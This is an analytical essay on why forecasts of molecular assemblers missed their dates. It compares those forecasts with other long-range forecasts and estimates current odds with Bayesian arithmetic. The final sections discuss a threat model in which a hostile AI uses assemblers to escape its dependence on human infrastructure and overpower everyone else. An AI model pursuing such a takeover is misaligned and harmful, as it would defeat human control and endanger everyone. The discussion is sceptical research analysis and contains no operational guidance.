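Drexler's engineering work analyzes what a machine could do once built. Even if that analysis is correct, it isn't enough to forecast a date for the machine, because the date also depends on how many steps lead from designed proteins to the machine and how long each one takes.

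The National Academies' report put this kind of work outside both conventional science, which looks for new knowledge, and conventional engineering, which designs things people can build more or less immediately. So almost nobody had practice estimating how long development would take. The date depended on all the steps between the next experiment, which scientists could judge, and the finished factory, which Drexler could judge.

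Drexler's argument from living cells had a similar gap. Jones agrees that cells prove nanoscale machines are possible. But cells work by self-assembly and harnessing random thermal motion, whereas Drexler's later designs use stiff gears and bearings. The ribosome is therefore good evidence that similar machines are possible, but much weaker evidence of how soon engineers could build Drexler's designs.

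Careless readers were only partly to blame, since Drexler gave dates himself and Von Ehr put his fortune behind one. The confusion also helps explain why experimental setbacks had so little effect on some later forecasts. Six years after Zyvex found that it could not place an atom where it wanted, Treder gave a forecast of "almost certainly" by 2020, provided the theory was correct. Zyvex's trouble did not contradict any calculation in *Nanosystems*, so anyone who took the calculations for a timetable had no reason to change the date.

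## How other long-range technology forecasts fared

Like assembler enthusiasts, many other technology forecasters were too confident about dates. Later reviews of long-range technology forecasts have mostly found that between a few per cent and half came true, depending heavily on how strictly the reviewers graded them. Missing the date for one ambitious machine is therefore ordinary, but the assembler is a worse case than most because so little of it existed when the forecast dates passed.

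Luke Muehlhauser surveyed old forecasting exercises for Open Philanthropy in *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* and found that we can learn less from these gradings than we might hope. Many of the forecasts are too imprecise to judge, few include a level of confidence, and there is seldom a baseline for judging how difficult they were.

### A hundred innovations by 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned futurist, and his colleague Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, examined a grading of the list that Richard Albright published in 2002. Albright had asked eight experts to rate each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?"), and he counted a forecast as accurate if its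 average rating was 2 or lower. By that standard, about 45% of the forecasts were accurate.

Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates. Muehlhauser takes this to mean they expected at least 90 of the 100 innovations to arrive. His best evidence is the book's second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations, which they described as even-money bets "give or take a factor of five." That means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or chances between 17% and 83%, so they must have given the items on the main list a chance above 83%.

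Even on a more generous reading, the forecasters were too optimistic. If they meant only that 90 of the innovations each had a "great likelihood" of arriving, and that this could be as low as 65%, they should still have expected at least 58 successes.

The panel gave its best ratings to forecasts of cheap worldwide communication, business computing, satellite broadcasts to the home and many uses for lasers. It gave its worst ratings to two forecasts of human hibernation, the use of nuclear explosives for mining and power, and cheap defence against ballistic missiles. Elsewhere in the book, Kahn and Wiener suspected that fast-breeder nuclear reactors would be widely built in the 1980s and 1990s, but countries built only a handful.

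### Kurzweil's many scores

Kurzweil's record shows how much a score depends on who does the grading. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil counted 147 predictions for 2009 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and judged 127 of them (86%) correct or "essentially correct." He used "essentially correct" for predictions that were still a few years from coming true, and excused the delay because the book had dated them by decade. He also read his own wording generously, counting devices carried in shirt pockets as a success for his prediction that computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery.

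Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, divided the same book's forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers to rate them. They rated 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. Another organiser separately recruited a second group, which rated 30% true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false.

Kurzweil's forecasts for 2019, made twenty years ahead instead of ten, did much worse. In a follow-up, 34 volunteers rated 105 of them. Karnofsky (2022), in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, reports that 52% of the ratings were "false", and that false or weakly false ratings outnumbered true or weakly true ones by almost three to one. The volunteers were unanimous on only five forecasts, all of which they rated false and all of which were about virtual reality or lifelike remote communication. The forecast they rated most accurate was that there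 would still be a human underclass.

The programmer Dan Luu put Kurzweil's accuracy at 7%, with 4 predictions correct out of the 59 he could grade. He used a list from Wikipedia that one of Kurzweil's business partners had cited in support of the 86% figure.

| Forecasts | Grader | Number graded | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener, for 2000 | Albright's panel of eight | 100 | 45% |
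| Kurzweil, for 2009 | Kurzweil | 147 | 86%, including near misses |
| Kurzweil, for 2009 | Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 | 42% of ratings |
| Kurzweil, for 2009 | Second volunteer group | 172 | 30% of ratings |
| Kurzweil, for 2019 | 34 volunteers | 105 | About 24% of ratings |
| Kurzweil, various dates | Luu | 59 | 7% |
| Isaac Asimov, 30 years or more ahead | Arb Research | 52 | 44% |
| Arthur C. Clarke, the same | Arb Research | 277 | 47% |
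| Robert Heinlein, the same | Arb Research | 60 | 32% |

### Why Karnofsky and Luu disagree

The last three rows come from a study that Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, commissioned from the consultancy Arb Research. He had argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, and critics replied that nobody can say anything useful about the distant future. To test that reply, he wanted people who had thought about technology but were not famous for being right, and he chose the "Big Three" science fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century after a quick web search for the phrase. Arb collected about a third of their nonfiction and graded the predictions in it. Karnofsky judged Asimov's record impressive, Heinlein's poor and Clarke's somewhere in between, and the overall record fine.

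Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found that nobody he could score got more than 10% of their predictions right. He then added some people he remembered as good forecasters, such as the software engineer Steve Yegge, who was right on about half of nine predictions. Luu admitted that picking people from memory could bias the comparison. Yegge was also mostly predicting five to ten years ahead in his own field, which is easier than forecasting the world of 2019 from 1999.

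Both samples are biased. A reader of Karnofsky's essay suggested that writers whose visions of the future aged badly would never have become the Big Three. Wikipedia's list probably favours people who became known for bold claims. Kurzweil is the only forecaster both men discuss, and they disagree about him too. Karnofsky calls Kurzweil's record "mediocre" to "fine."

Vague statements account for more of the gap. Most of the predictions Arb found had no date, so its graders usually used the same author's average horizon. The person who collected the data agreed that most entries were very far from questions with a clear yes-or-no answer. Luu excluded such statements. He objected, for example, that Arb had marked as correct a passage that only asked whether computers would make professional sport less interesting. Heinlein had forecast that a giant radar net with an electronic "brain" would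 control all aircraft. Arb marked this correct, then changed the grade to "ambiguous" after a challenge from a reader who thought the forecast was wrong.

Karnofsky also left ambiguous cases and near misses out of his percentages, whereas Luu counted a near miss as a miss. If we count all of Arb's unclear cases as misses, Asimov falls to 35%, Clarke to 40% and Heinlein to 28%. These figures are still far above 7%, so the different treatment of unclear cases can't explain most of the gap.

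How literally the graders read a forecast probably matters more. Luu judged forecasts as written and said he would have marked quite a few of Arb's "unambiguously right" predictions wrong.

Scores also depend on how graders treat a forecast that makes several claims at once. One reader who regraded Kurzweil gave him only 10–20%, and thought this was mainly because every part of a forecast had to be basically right, whereas Armstrong would accept "weakly true" if most of it was. Suppose a forecast makes three independent claims, each with a 60% chance of being correct. Grading them separately would give an average score of about 60%, while requiring all three to be correct would give 0.6³, or about 22%. Futurists tend to write long, detailed sentences, so the second rule lowers their scores considerably.

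Luu accused Karnofsky of rounding up in favour of a conclusion Karnofsky already held. Luu has a good case on Kurzweil's forecasts for 2019. When the ratings for each forecast are averaged, only 3 of the 105 forecasts round to "true" and 32 round to "false." Luu also complained that the volunteers' totals are meaningless because people skipped questions. That complaint is weaker, since 24 of the 34 volunteers rated every forecast and supplied about four-fifths of the ratings.

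Luu's standard is the right one for anyone who might plan around a date. Karnofsky's is good enough to show that thoughtful people are not guessing blindly, but an average hit rate is weak evidence about their boldest claims. Luu noticed that Kurzweil's few correct predictions were mostly safe ones, such as that the economy would not collapse. Arb's data include a small set of difficult technology predictions with definite dates, which are closer to the assembler forecasts. Of these 25 predictions by three writers, 11 were right, 7 were wrong and 7 were unclear. That is respectable, but the sample is too small and the grades too disputed to support a general rate.

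Spicer (2025), in *Automating Arb’s Big Three Report*, used a language model to extract and score the predictions in a single Asimov article. Ten of those predictions were also on Arb's list, and seven of the ten got the same score. The model was generally harsher. But Spicer had adjusted its instructions to bring its scores closer to Arb's, so the agreement is not independent support for Arb's scores.

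### The assembler as one entry on the list

Every assembler forecast whose date has passed has failed, but this 0% success rate isn't directly comparable with the percentages above. Kahn and Wiener's list covers many separate technologies, while the assembler forecasters all predicted the same machine, so their failures aren't independent. It is fairer to treat the assembler as one entry on such a list. More than half of Kahn and Wiener's entries failed, so the assembler's failure is not surprising.

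Such overconfidence was also common among other forecasters. Treder's "almost certainly" by 2020 expresses about as much confidence as Kahn and Wiener apparently had in a hundred innovations at once. *Futurism's Track Record* reviews many old predictions and gives the impression that futurists judge what is feasible much better than when it will arrive. Drexler may fit that pattern, but nobody can confirm that he was right about feasibility until somebody builds an assembler.

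### Fusion power

Fusion is the usual example of a technology whose predicted arrival keeps moving later, and no power station runs on it today. The Indian physicist Homi Bhabha told a United Nations conference in 1955 that people would learn to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. In 1960 Clarke imagined factories, "perhaps before the end of this century," using cheap thermonuclear power to extract metals from seawater. Arb graded this as wrong, though Clarke's "one can imagine" makes it closer to a mild expectation.

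The delays continue even after construction begins. In 2006 the partners in ITER, the international fusion experiment in France, planned to start it up in 2016. In 2024 its managers set the start of research operations for 2034, again ten years away.

Fusion researchers also blamed a lack of money for missed dates, but their explanation is more useful than Drexler's or Peterson's because it can be checked against a published plan. The plan, issued by the US government in 1976, gave different dates for different budgets. It projected a demonstration reactor by about 1990 with the largest budget and none at all with the smallest. Actual spending was far below the largest budget, so the missed 1990 date doesn't show that the forecast was wrong.

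Fusion has had far more money than assemblers. ITER alone will cost more than $20 billion, while identifiable assembler projects received roughly $73 million. Large budgets therefore don't guarantee that a forecast date will hold, which weakens the argument that neglect explains the assembler's delay. Fusion researchers have also passed a clear milestone. In December 2022, a laser laboratory in California got more fusion energy out of a fuel pellet (3.15 megajoules) than the laser light delivered to it (2.05 megajoules), although the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid. No comparable experiment has shown an assembler working, even inefficiently.

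### AI milestones that came early

Recent AI forecasters have made the opposite mistake and underestimated progress. In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted AI scores for June 2022. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the results. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, they expected the best model to score 12.7%, and many thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely. A Google model reached about 50%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of subjects, they expected 57.1%, and the best score was 67.5%. Forecasters in the follow-up contest for 2023 knew these results and still predicted scores that were too low.

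The best comparison between forecasts about AI and forecasts about physical technology comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held between June and October 2022. Its 169 participants included experts in each subject and "superforecasters," people with a record of accurate prediction. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) compares those answers with the forecasts. For the AI questions, the table gives the probability that each group assigned to the actual outcome.

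| Question | Superforecasters | Experts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reaches gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | It did, in July 2025 |
| AI score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | Higher than expected |
| AI score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | Higher than expected |
| AI score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% | Higher than expected |
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, 2024 | $4.50 per kg | $3.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg |
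| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, 2024 | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI and worse on climate technology because they expected faster progress in both. Neither group was more accurate overall, and individuals in both groups failed to beat formulas that assumed no change or extended the current trend.

Predictions about AI are sometimes too bold, especially when they concern business and politics. State of AI Report's *Predictions* grades the annual survey's own one-year forecasts. Of the ten made in 2025, it lists two as hits, five as partial successes and three as misses. It argues that a prediction that comes true late should still count as a miss, which is a stricter rule than Kurzweil applied to himself.

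The AI milestones in the table also had exact tests. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) argues that a forecast date is meaningful only if the target is operationally defined and the measurements behind the date are comparable. A forecast of an Olympiad gold meets that condition, but a forecast of "human-level AI" often doesn't. So when AI reaches a well-defined milestone earlier than forecast, that doesn't show that every forecast for a loosely defined one is too late.

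### Software against manufacturing

The tournament suggests that people now expect too little of software and too much of physical technology. General optimism or pessimism can't explain the result, because the same participants answered both sets of questions in the same months. But the result is based on four AI questions and two climate questions, all covering about three years. Green hydrogen and carbon capture also depend on subsidies and energy prices as well as engineering.

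Older gradings weakly support the same pattern. Kahn and Wiener did best on communications and computing, although that category includes satellites and lasers, which are hardware. One reader who graded Kurzweil's predictions thought he had overestimated changes in hardware and biology and done much better on software. Kurzweil limits his law of accelerating returns to information technologies and warns against applying it to things like the number of blades on a razor, but he should have been more careful about extending it to assemblers.

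There are strong exceptions in both directions. Solar panels are manufactured objects, but they became cheap much faster than most official projections had predicted. AI forecasts were too early for decades. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, expected that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do, and the Singularity Institute's best guess for superhuman AI was around 2008 or 2010. AI forecasts began to be too late when researchers found methods that improved reliably with more computing power.

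How quickly and cheaply engineers can try again may matter more than whether the product is software. Factories make solar panels by the million, and an AI laboratory can train many small models before a large one, but each big fusion experiment takes a decade or more to build. Drexler's dates relied on experiments taking about a day. Zyvex and the Ottawa team spent years on the microscope's tip before they could begin such rapid trial and error.

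## Whether the date kept receding, and what the odds are now

Ted Waitt and James Lewis both brought up the saying that molecular assemblers are always twenty years away. This is roughly true of the forecasters as a group, although they usually predicted fifteen years. Drexler is an exception, because his main dates stayed about the same until they passed.

Forty years without an assembler should also lower the estimated chance of getting one in the next twenty. How much lower depends mostly on how much of that time people spent trying to build one.

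### The forecasts together

The table includes only forecasts that meet the strict test, so it leaves out forecasts of lesser machines, such as Von Ehr's forecast of rudimentary systems by 2020 and Moriarty's of small solid objects by about 2044.

| Made | Forecaster | Year named | Horizon in years | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Drexler, *Engines* | 1996–2036 | 10–50 | Open |
| 1992 | Drexler, interview and Senate | 2007 | 15 | Miss, at low confidence |
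| 1994 | Drexler, for people counting on the benefits | 2014 | 20 | Miss |
| 1995 | Smalley | 2000 | 5 | Miss |
| 1995 | Birge | 2005 | 10 | Miss |
| 1995 | Hall | 2010 | 15 | Miss |
| 1995 | Drexler, *Wired* | 2015 | 20 | Miss |
| 1995 | Brenner | 2025 | 30 | Miss |
| 1995 | Drexler, *Extropy*, fully developed assemblers | 2026 | 31 | Miss, with weeks left |
| 1997 | Von Ehr | 2007–2012 | 10–15 | Miss |
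| 1999 | Yudkowsky | 2010 | 11 | Miss |
| 2003 | Phoenix | 2033 | 30 | Open |
| 2003 | Peterson, if funded | 2013–2018 | 10–15 | Void |
| 2004 | Von Ehr | 2014 | 10 | Miss, at low confidence |
| 2005 | Treder, "likely" | 2015 | 10 | Miss |
| 2005 | Treder, "almost certainly" | 2020 | 15 | Miss |
| 2005 | Kurzweil | About 2025 | 20 | Miss |
| About 2006 | Institute for the Future | Mid-2050s | 50 | Open |
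| 2007 | Roadmap, Level 3 | 2022–2037 | 15–30 | Open |
| 2008 | *How long?* | 2010–2020 | 2–12 | Miss |
| 2013 | Burke | 2040 | 27 | Open |
| 2013 | Hanson | 2113–2313 | 100–300 | Open |
| 2015 | Drexler and Phoenix, if funded | 2025 | 10 | Void |
| 2022 | Snodin, if the machine is feasible | 2110 | 88 | Open |
| 2024 | Kurzweil | The 2030s | 6–15 | Open |

Fifteen of the 25 forecasts have failed, and their median horizon was fifteen years. Only three of the fifteen had a horizon of exactly twenty years, and two of those were the same estimate restated by Drexler.

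### Did the date recede?

If forecasters always expect assemblers to be the same number of years away, a forecast made ten years later should name a year ten years later. The next table tests this, using the midpoint of each forecast range. It omits *Engines*, the only entry from the 1980s.

| Forecasts made | Number | Median year named | Median horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992–1999 | 10 | 2010 | 15 years |
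| 2003–2008 | 9 | 2020 | 15 years |
| 2013–2024 | 5 | 2040 | 27 years |

The saying that a technology is always twenty years away fits the forecasts from the 1990s and 2000s almost perfectly, except that the median horizon was fifteen years. After that the median grew, partly because the last group includes Hanson and Snodin, who thought assemblers were very far off. The groups are small and many of the forecasters knew each other, so the match between the first two groups is partly luck.

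The date receded mostly because new people named later years. Between 1986 and 1995, Drexler's dates for the arrival of molecular manufacturing all fell between 2007 and 2016, taking the midpoint of the range in *Engines*. They moved from 2016 to 2007, then to 2014 and 2015, which is not a steady retreat. The 2026 date in *Extropy* is later, but it was for fully developed assemblers, not the first one. He then let 2007, 2014 and 2015 pass without naming a new unconditional year. His forecasts failed, but he deserves some credit for not pushing the date back each time, which would have kept them from being tested.

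James Burke's predicted date has also barely changed. His original date was 2042, and a 2018 headline quoted by the Foresight Institute put nanofabricators 25 years away, which would be 2043.

Von Ehr and Kurzweil did postpone their dates. Measured from the middle of each range, Von Ehr's date slipped by about eight months a year between 1997 and 2004, and Kurzweil's by about six months a year between 2005 and 2024. A date that is always twenty years away slips by twelve months a year, so even in these two forecasts the time remaining was shrinking.

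Forecasts conditional on funding recede until the funding arrives, because they count years from that point. In 2003, Peterson estimated that the project would take 10–15 years, and in 2015 Drexler and Phoenix thought a decade might be enough. In Bayesian Investor's *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast* (2022), Peter McCluskey guessed that the research might take 10–20 years on a typical budget. The estimated work remaining was no smaller in 2022 than in 2003. Either very little of the work was done in between, or the forecasters paid little attention to the progress made.

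A forecast date can also recede without any inconsistency. Someone who believes that assemblers have a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year will give even odds of one arriving within twenty years, whether asked in 1986, 2006 or 2026. But never changing the 3.4% is a mistake, because a long run of years without assemblers is evidence that the true figure is lower.

### What forty empty years do to the odds

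Nobody knows the hazard rate for molecular assemblers, which is the chance that the first one arrives in the next year, given that none has arrived yet. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule for estimating an unknown rate starts by treating every possible rate *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

1. If the rate is *p*, the chance of *n* empty years in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Averaged over all values of *p*, this comes to 1/(*n* + 1).
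2. By the same reasoning, the chance of *n* + *m* empty years is 1/(*n* + *m* + 1).
3. Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that the next *m* years are empty too, given that the first *n* were. It is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1).
4. The chance of an arrival in the next *m* years is whatever remains, *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1).

From 1986 to 2026 is 40 years, so the chance of an assembler in the next 20 is 20/61, or about 33%. Counting from Feynman's 1959 lecture gives 20/88, or about 23%.

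Both figures are probably too high. With *n* = 0, the rule would have given a 91% chance of an assembler by 1996, a more confident forecast than any Drexler wrote. It also gives 1/42, or 2.4%, for 2027 alone, although no laboratory is within a year of passing the strict test. The rule gives such high figures because it starts by assuming that a 90% chance every year is as plausible as a 1% chance.

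A more realistic calculation starts with two models of how hard the problem is. An assembler has an even chance of arriving within 20 years in the fast model, and within 200 years in the slow one. Suppose that in 1986 we thought the two models equally likely.

1. In the fast model, the chance of 40 empty years is ½ × ½, or 25%.
2. In the slow model, it is 2^(−40/200), or 87%.
3. The fast model's share of the total is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.87), so it falls from 50% to about 22%. The slow model rises to 78%.
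4. Over the next 20 years, the fast model gives a 50% chance of an assembler and the slow one gives 1 − 2^(−20/200), or 6.7%.
5. Weighting these by the new shares gives 0.22 × 0.50 + 0.78 × 0.067, or about 16%.

The same calculation would have given 28% in 1986. The inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured how hard the problem is, and a different half-life would change the result.

Neither Laplace's rule nor the two-model calculation allows for the possibility that nobody can ever build the machine. Snodin guessed in 2022 that advanced nanotechnology had a 20–70% chance of being feasible in principle. If we add a third model in which an assembler is impossible, and give all three models equal probability in 1986, the chance of one being built in the next 20 years drops to about 9%.

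### Counting effort instead of years

Drexler's supporters reasonably object that a year without an assembler counts against assemblers only if somebody was trying to build one, and for most of the forty years hardly anyone was.

The physicist Richard Jones told Open Philanthropy that about $150 million over ten years would significantly enlarge the field. If we count that rate, $15 million a year, as serious effort, the roughly $73 million that identifiable projects received paid for about five years of it.

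Running the two models on five years of effort instead of forty calendar years changes the result a good deal. The fast model gives a 2^(−5/20), or 84%, chance of no assembler so far, and the slow model gives 2^(−5/200), or 98%. The fast model's share of the probability is then 0.84/(0.84 + 0.98), or about 46%, slightly below the 50% it started with. Over the next 20 years of serious effort, the chance of an assembler is 0.46 × 0.50 + 0.54 × 0.067, or about 27%.

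But the next 20 calendar years may contain far less than 20 years of serious effort. If effort continues at the past rate of five years' worth every forty years, they will contain only two and a half. The fast model then gives an 8.3% chance of success and the slow one 0.9%, for a combined chance of about 4%. So although neglect is a good excuse for the missed dates, it is a poor reason to expect an assembler soon without some reason to think that effort is about to increase.

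The estimate of five years of effort could easily be too low. Snodin guessed in 2022 that $10–100 million a year was already going to work fairly well directed at advanced nanotechnology, mostly at Zyvex and the Ottawa company. If a year of effort costs $15 million, the top of that range pays for almost seven years of effort each calendar year. If the world has put in 30 years of effort since 1986, the fast model's estimate falls to about 28%, not far above its estimate of 22% based on calendar years. Money is also a crude measure of effort. Zyvex, for example, had plenty of microscopes but no design.

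### Hanson's distance estimate

In *My Critique Of Drexler*, Robin Hanson guessed that the world had come about 10–30% of the way to full nanotechnology in the 27 years since *Engines*, "with no noticeable acceleration." He concluded that one to three centuries remained.

The arithmetic gives a somewhat earlier range than Hanson's one to three centuries. If a fraction *f* of the work took 27 years and the pace stays constant, the rest takes 27 × (1 − *f*)/*f* years. That is 63 years at 30% and 243 years at 10%, or 2076 to 2256 counting from 2013. Hanson's range would fit progress of about 8–21%. He was offering a guess and may have rounded, but rounding 63 years up to a century adds 37.

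His estimate also requires a measure of distance, and he asked for better ones. One reader replied on Overcoming Bias that DNA origami had increased the complexity of atomically precise structures about tenfold in a decade, and that the trend looked exponential. On an exponential trend, the first 10% of the distance can take far longer than the rest. The reader thought that tools for inspecting the results were improving more slowly, but that this would probably delay progress by no more than a decade.

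We can check the exponential argument against later results. The DNA structures of 2017 had roughly 100 million atoms, and a tenfold increase per decade would bring them to a billion in 2027, the number Drexler allowed for a complete self-copying assembler. Nobody is about to build such an assembler from DNA next year, so atom count must be a poor measure of how close a structure is to being one. Hanson's linear guess has held up better so far, though it rests only on his impression of the field.

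Snodin's estimate of past progress was at the pessimistic end of Hanson's range. He thought the field had covered perhaps 10% of the distance in 35 years. At that pace, the rest would take another 315 years. Yet his median date was 2110, assuming the technology is feasible. To cover the remaining 90% in 88 years, the field would have to advance about three and a half times as fast as it had until then.

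### Estimates since 2022

Few people have published explicit probabilities in the past five years, and their estimates are far apart. The largest crowd is the 36 traders on Manifold's *Will a complex nanoscale self-replicating assembler be developed before 2040?*

| Source of the estimate | Date | People | Chance by 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snodin, advanced nanotechnology by any route | 2022 | 1 | 4–5% |
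| Metaculus, molecular nanotechnology "proven feasible" | December 2024 | 19 | 56% |
| *Will atomically precise manufacturing systems be developed before 2040?* | March 2025 | 3 | 59% |
| Manifold, self-replicating assembler | February 2026 | 36 | 53% |

The 53% probability is for a device much easier to build than an assembler. It has to copy itself within 72 hours with 99% accuracy, but it needs only 1,000 non-hydrogen atoms and never has to make anything except copies. One commenter asked why existing work with self-copying RNA would not already qualify. The market with three traders has stricter conditions, including a 99.99% success rate for each bond, but its odds are weak evidence because so few people have bet, and only with play money.

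Prices for 2030 suggest that traders pay little attention to such conditions. Traders gave 14% to *Will atomically precise manufacturing systems be developed before 2030?*, which requires only a basic system, and 13% in May 2026 to *Will consequential atomically precise manufacturing systems be developed before 2030?*, which has much stricter conditions. Together, the prices imply that a basic system, if developed, would almost certainly turn into a factory before the decade ended. With so few traders and so little at stake, it is more likely that nobody has compared the two prices.

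Snodin's estimate is easier to defend. Over the 13 years to 2040, the two-model calculation gives about 12% on the calendar clock and about 3% on the effort clock if spending continues at its past rate. His 4–5% lies between them. The experts Open Philanthropy interviewed also thought a sudden jump in dangerous capabilities was extremely unlikely to surprise a close observer of the field, unless a secret project built the technology. In 2026 such an observer would see one microscope placing carbon atoms in pairs. This is a reason to set the odds lower than those from formulas that treat next year as no less likely than any other.

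More than half of Snodin's figure came from the possibility that AI would lead to the technology. He put the chance of transformative AI by 2040 at 16%, defining it as AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. He multiplied that by a 50% chance that the technology is feasible and a 40% chance that the AI would lead to it in time, which gives about 3%. The 16% now looks much too low.

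## What the record implies for AI takeover arguments

If AI is the likeliest route to an assembler, the missed dates also matter to people who fear that a hostile AI would use one. The machine would free the AI from the workers, factories and power stations it would otherwise depend on. Arguments for a takeover of this kind draw on five claims, which people tend to accept or reject as a package:

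1. Assemblers are possible.
2. They will come soon.
3. They will come suddenly, with little time between early laboratory work and a working factory.
4. Whoever has them first can overpower everyone else.
5. An AI much more intelligent than people could build them quickly.

The missed dates directly test only the claim that assemblers will come soon, and they are strong evidence against it when people do the research. They are only weak evidence about whether assemblers are possible. If we give equal probability in 1986 to the fast, slow and impossible models used earlier, the chance that assemblers are possible starts at 67%. Forty years without an assembler lower it to 53%, or only to 65% if those years contained about five years' worth of serious effort.

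Nobody has an assembler, or a superintelligence to work on one, so the claim that the first holder would win is untested. The evidence on whether assemblers would arrive suddenly is indirect. The steps reached so far came decades apart, with 37 years between IBM's xenon letters and the Ottawa team's carbon structures.

An AI takeover argument doesn't have to assume that people would build assemblers by the forecast dates. If an AI could build them in a year, it wouldn't matter that people had failed to do so in forty years. Anyone who cites the missed dates against the argument therefore has to explain why a failure by human researchers should lower our confidence in a claim about AI.

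### Discounting the next warning

One reason the assembler record may bear on AI takeover arguments is that the same people are making the same kind of argument. Yudkowsky expected assemblers by 2010 and helped found an institute to build a superintelligence before they arrived. His later takeover scenarios also use assemblers. For both technologies, he started from what physics allows, expected very fast growth past some threshold, and concluded that whoever crossed it first would decide everyone's future. Because this community was so confident about assemblers and so wrong about when they would arrive, outsiders have a reason to discount its confidence about AI.

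An invented example shows how large the discount should be. Suppose we think it equally plausible that events the community calls 90% likely happen 90% of the time or only 50% of the time. We would then read its next 90% claim as 70%. The failed assembler dates count as roughly one failure because the forecasters relied on each other. One failure is five times as likely if the true figure is 50%, so after the assembler dates we should read the next 90% claim as about 57%. That 13-point discount is worth making, but a 57% chance of catastrophe would still be alarming.

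However, the discount shouldn't apply only to people who worry about AI. Smalley and Birge had no stake in Drexler's programme and gave *Wired* earlier dates than he did. Having been too optimistic about assemblers also doesn't mean someone is too optimistic about AI, where professional forecasters have recently underestimated progress. The discount applies more to testimony, as in the dispute over deferring to Yudkowsky, than to arguments readers can check themselves.

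### Faster researchers

Yudkowsky's defenders can reply that most of the old dates assumed human researchers. Drexler's fifteen-year plan consisted of steps for ordinary laboratories, and Von Ehr was paying human chemists and engineers. Drexler did assume AI engineers for his cell repair machines, however, and Kurzweil expected AI and assemblers to speed each other up. Even so, the time people have taken may be a poor guide to how long a superintelligence would need. One reader of *My Critique Of Drexler* accepted an estimate of one or two centuries for human minds but thought it perfectly reasonable to expect faster progress if machine intelligence did much of the work.

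Yudkowsky and Soares give the fullest recent version of this case in the nanotechnology supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that living things are far from the limits of physics because evolution is a poor design process. A mutation that improves reproduction by 3% takes 768 generations, on average, to spread through a population of 100,000. Changes that are useful only together are also hard to evolve. If each of five genes is present in a tenth of the population, only one organism in 100,000 has all five, whereas an engineer can make all five changes at once.

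Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the room for improvement with Robert Freitas's 1998 design for an artificial red blood cell. It is a pressure vessel of diamond or corundum, a thousandth of a millimetre across, that would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of natural cells. They accept that this exact design might not work. They also concede that sceptics are often right that a technology is further off than optimists believe, but they think sceptics are wrong mainly when they say it will never come.

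These arguments support the claim that much better machines are possible. The claim that they could be developed quickly depends on a separate judgement, that nanotechnology is "mostly like a cognitive challenge" and that the testing phase need not be very long. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to think at least 10,000 times faster than people, but faster thought does not speed up a chemical reaction or a microscope.

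*Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, another supplement to the book, discusses this problem. Its example is a three-hour shopping trip, with two hours on horseback and one in the shop. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes but doesn't shorten the hour in the shop, so the whole trip is only two and a half times as fast.

The general rule is Amdahl's law, which comes from computing. If physical work takes up a fraction *e* of a project's time and thinking becomes *s* times faster, the project becomes 1/(*e* + (1 − *e*)/*s*) times faster. With *e* at 20% and *s* at 10,000, the project speeds up almost exactly fivefold, so a century of human research would still take twenty years. Finishing it in one or two years would require cutting the time spent on physical work by at least nine-tenths.

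Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence could make such cuts. It might find the answer in existing data, run many quick tests in parallel, or build a device that works whichever of its ten best guesses is right. It might order one bacterium with the genes to make many drugs, instead of ordering each drug from a laboratory.

Yudkowsky and Soares's historical examples show smaller gains. The Human Genome Project finished two years ahead of its fifteen-year schedule, and researchers mapped most of the genome in the final two years. But the overall saving was only 13%, in a field where laboratories could already read DNA at the start. Their other example is general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915 and astronomers tested during the 1919 eclipse. Careful physicists could accept the theory before the eclipse because it explained a known oddity in Mercury's orbit. However, Einstein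 had to find a true theory and didn't have to make an apparatus work. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that humans did these things and a superintelligence should do better, which is fair, but we can't tell from these examples how much better.

The Ottawa experiments give each side some support. The team's published success rates for individual operations come from about 740 attempts. If each attempt took an hour, which is only a guess, they would add up to a month of microscope time. A designer who knew from the start which molecules to make might therefore have saved years.

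But the molecule that worked well on hydrogen-covered silicon was unreliable on bare silicon. Unless an AI could predict that from theory, it would have to find out in a laboratory, as people did. The old dates don't show how often an AI could make such predictions, because they measure how long people took without separating time spent thinking from time spent testing, or from years when hardly anyone was working on the problem.

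### Testing protein designs

AI systems already design proteins, which Drexler proposed as the starting material, but laboratories still have to test whether the designs work. Whether an AI could skip those tests depends on its success rate. Suppose one design in ten binds its target.

That success rate would be very useful to a laboratory that can test designs in batches. If each design has an independent 10% chance of working, a batch of 20 will contain at least one success about 88% of the time. In practice some targets are harder than others, so failures will tend to cluster.

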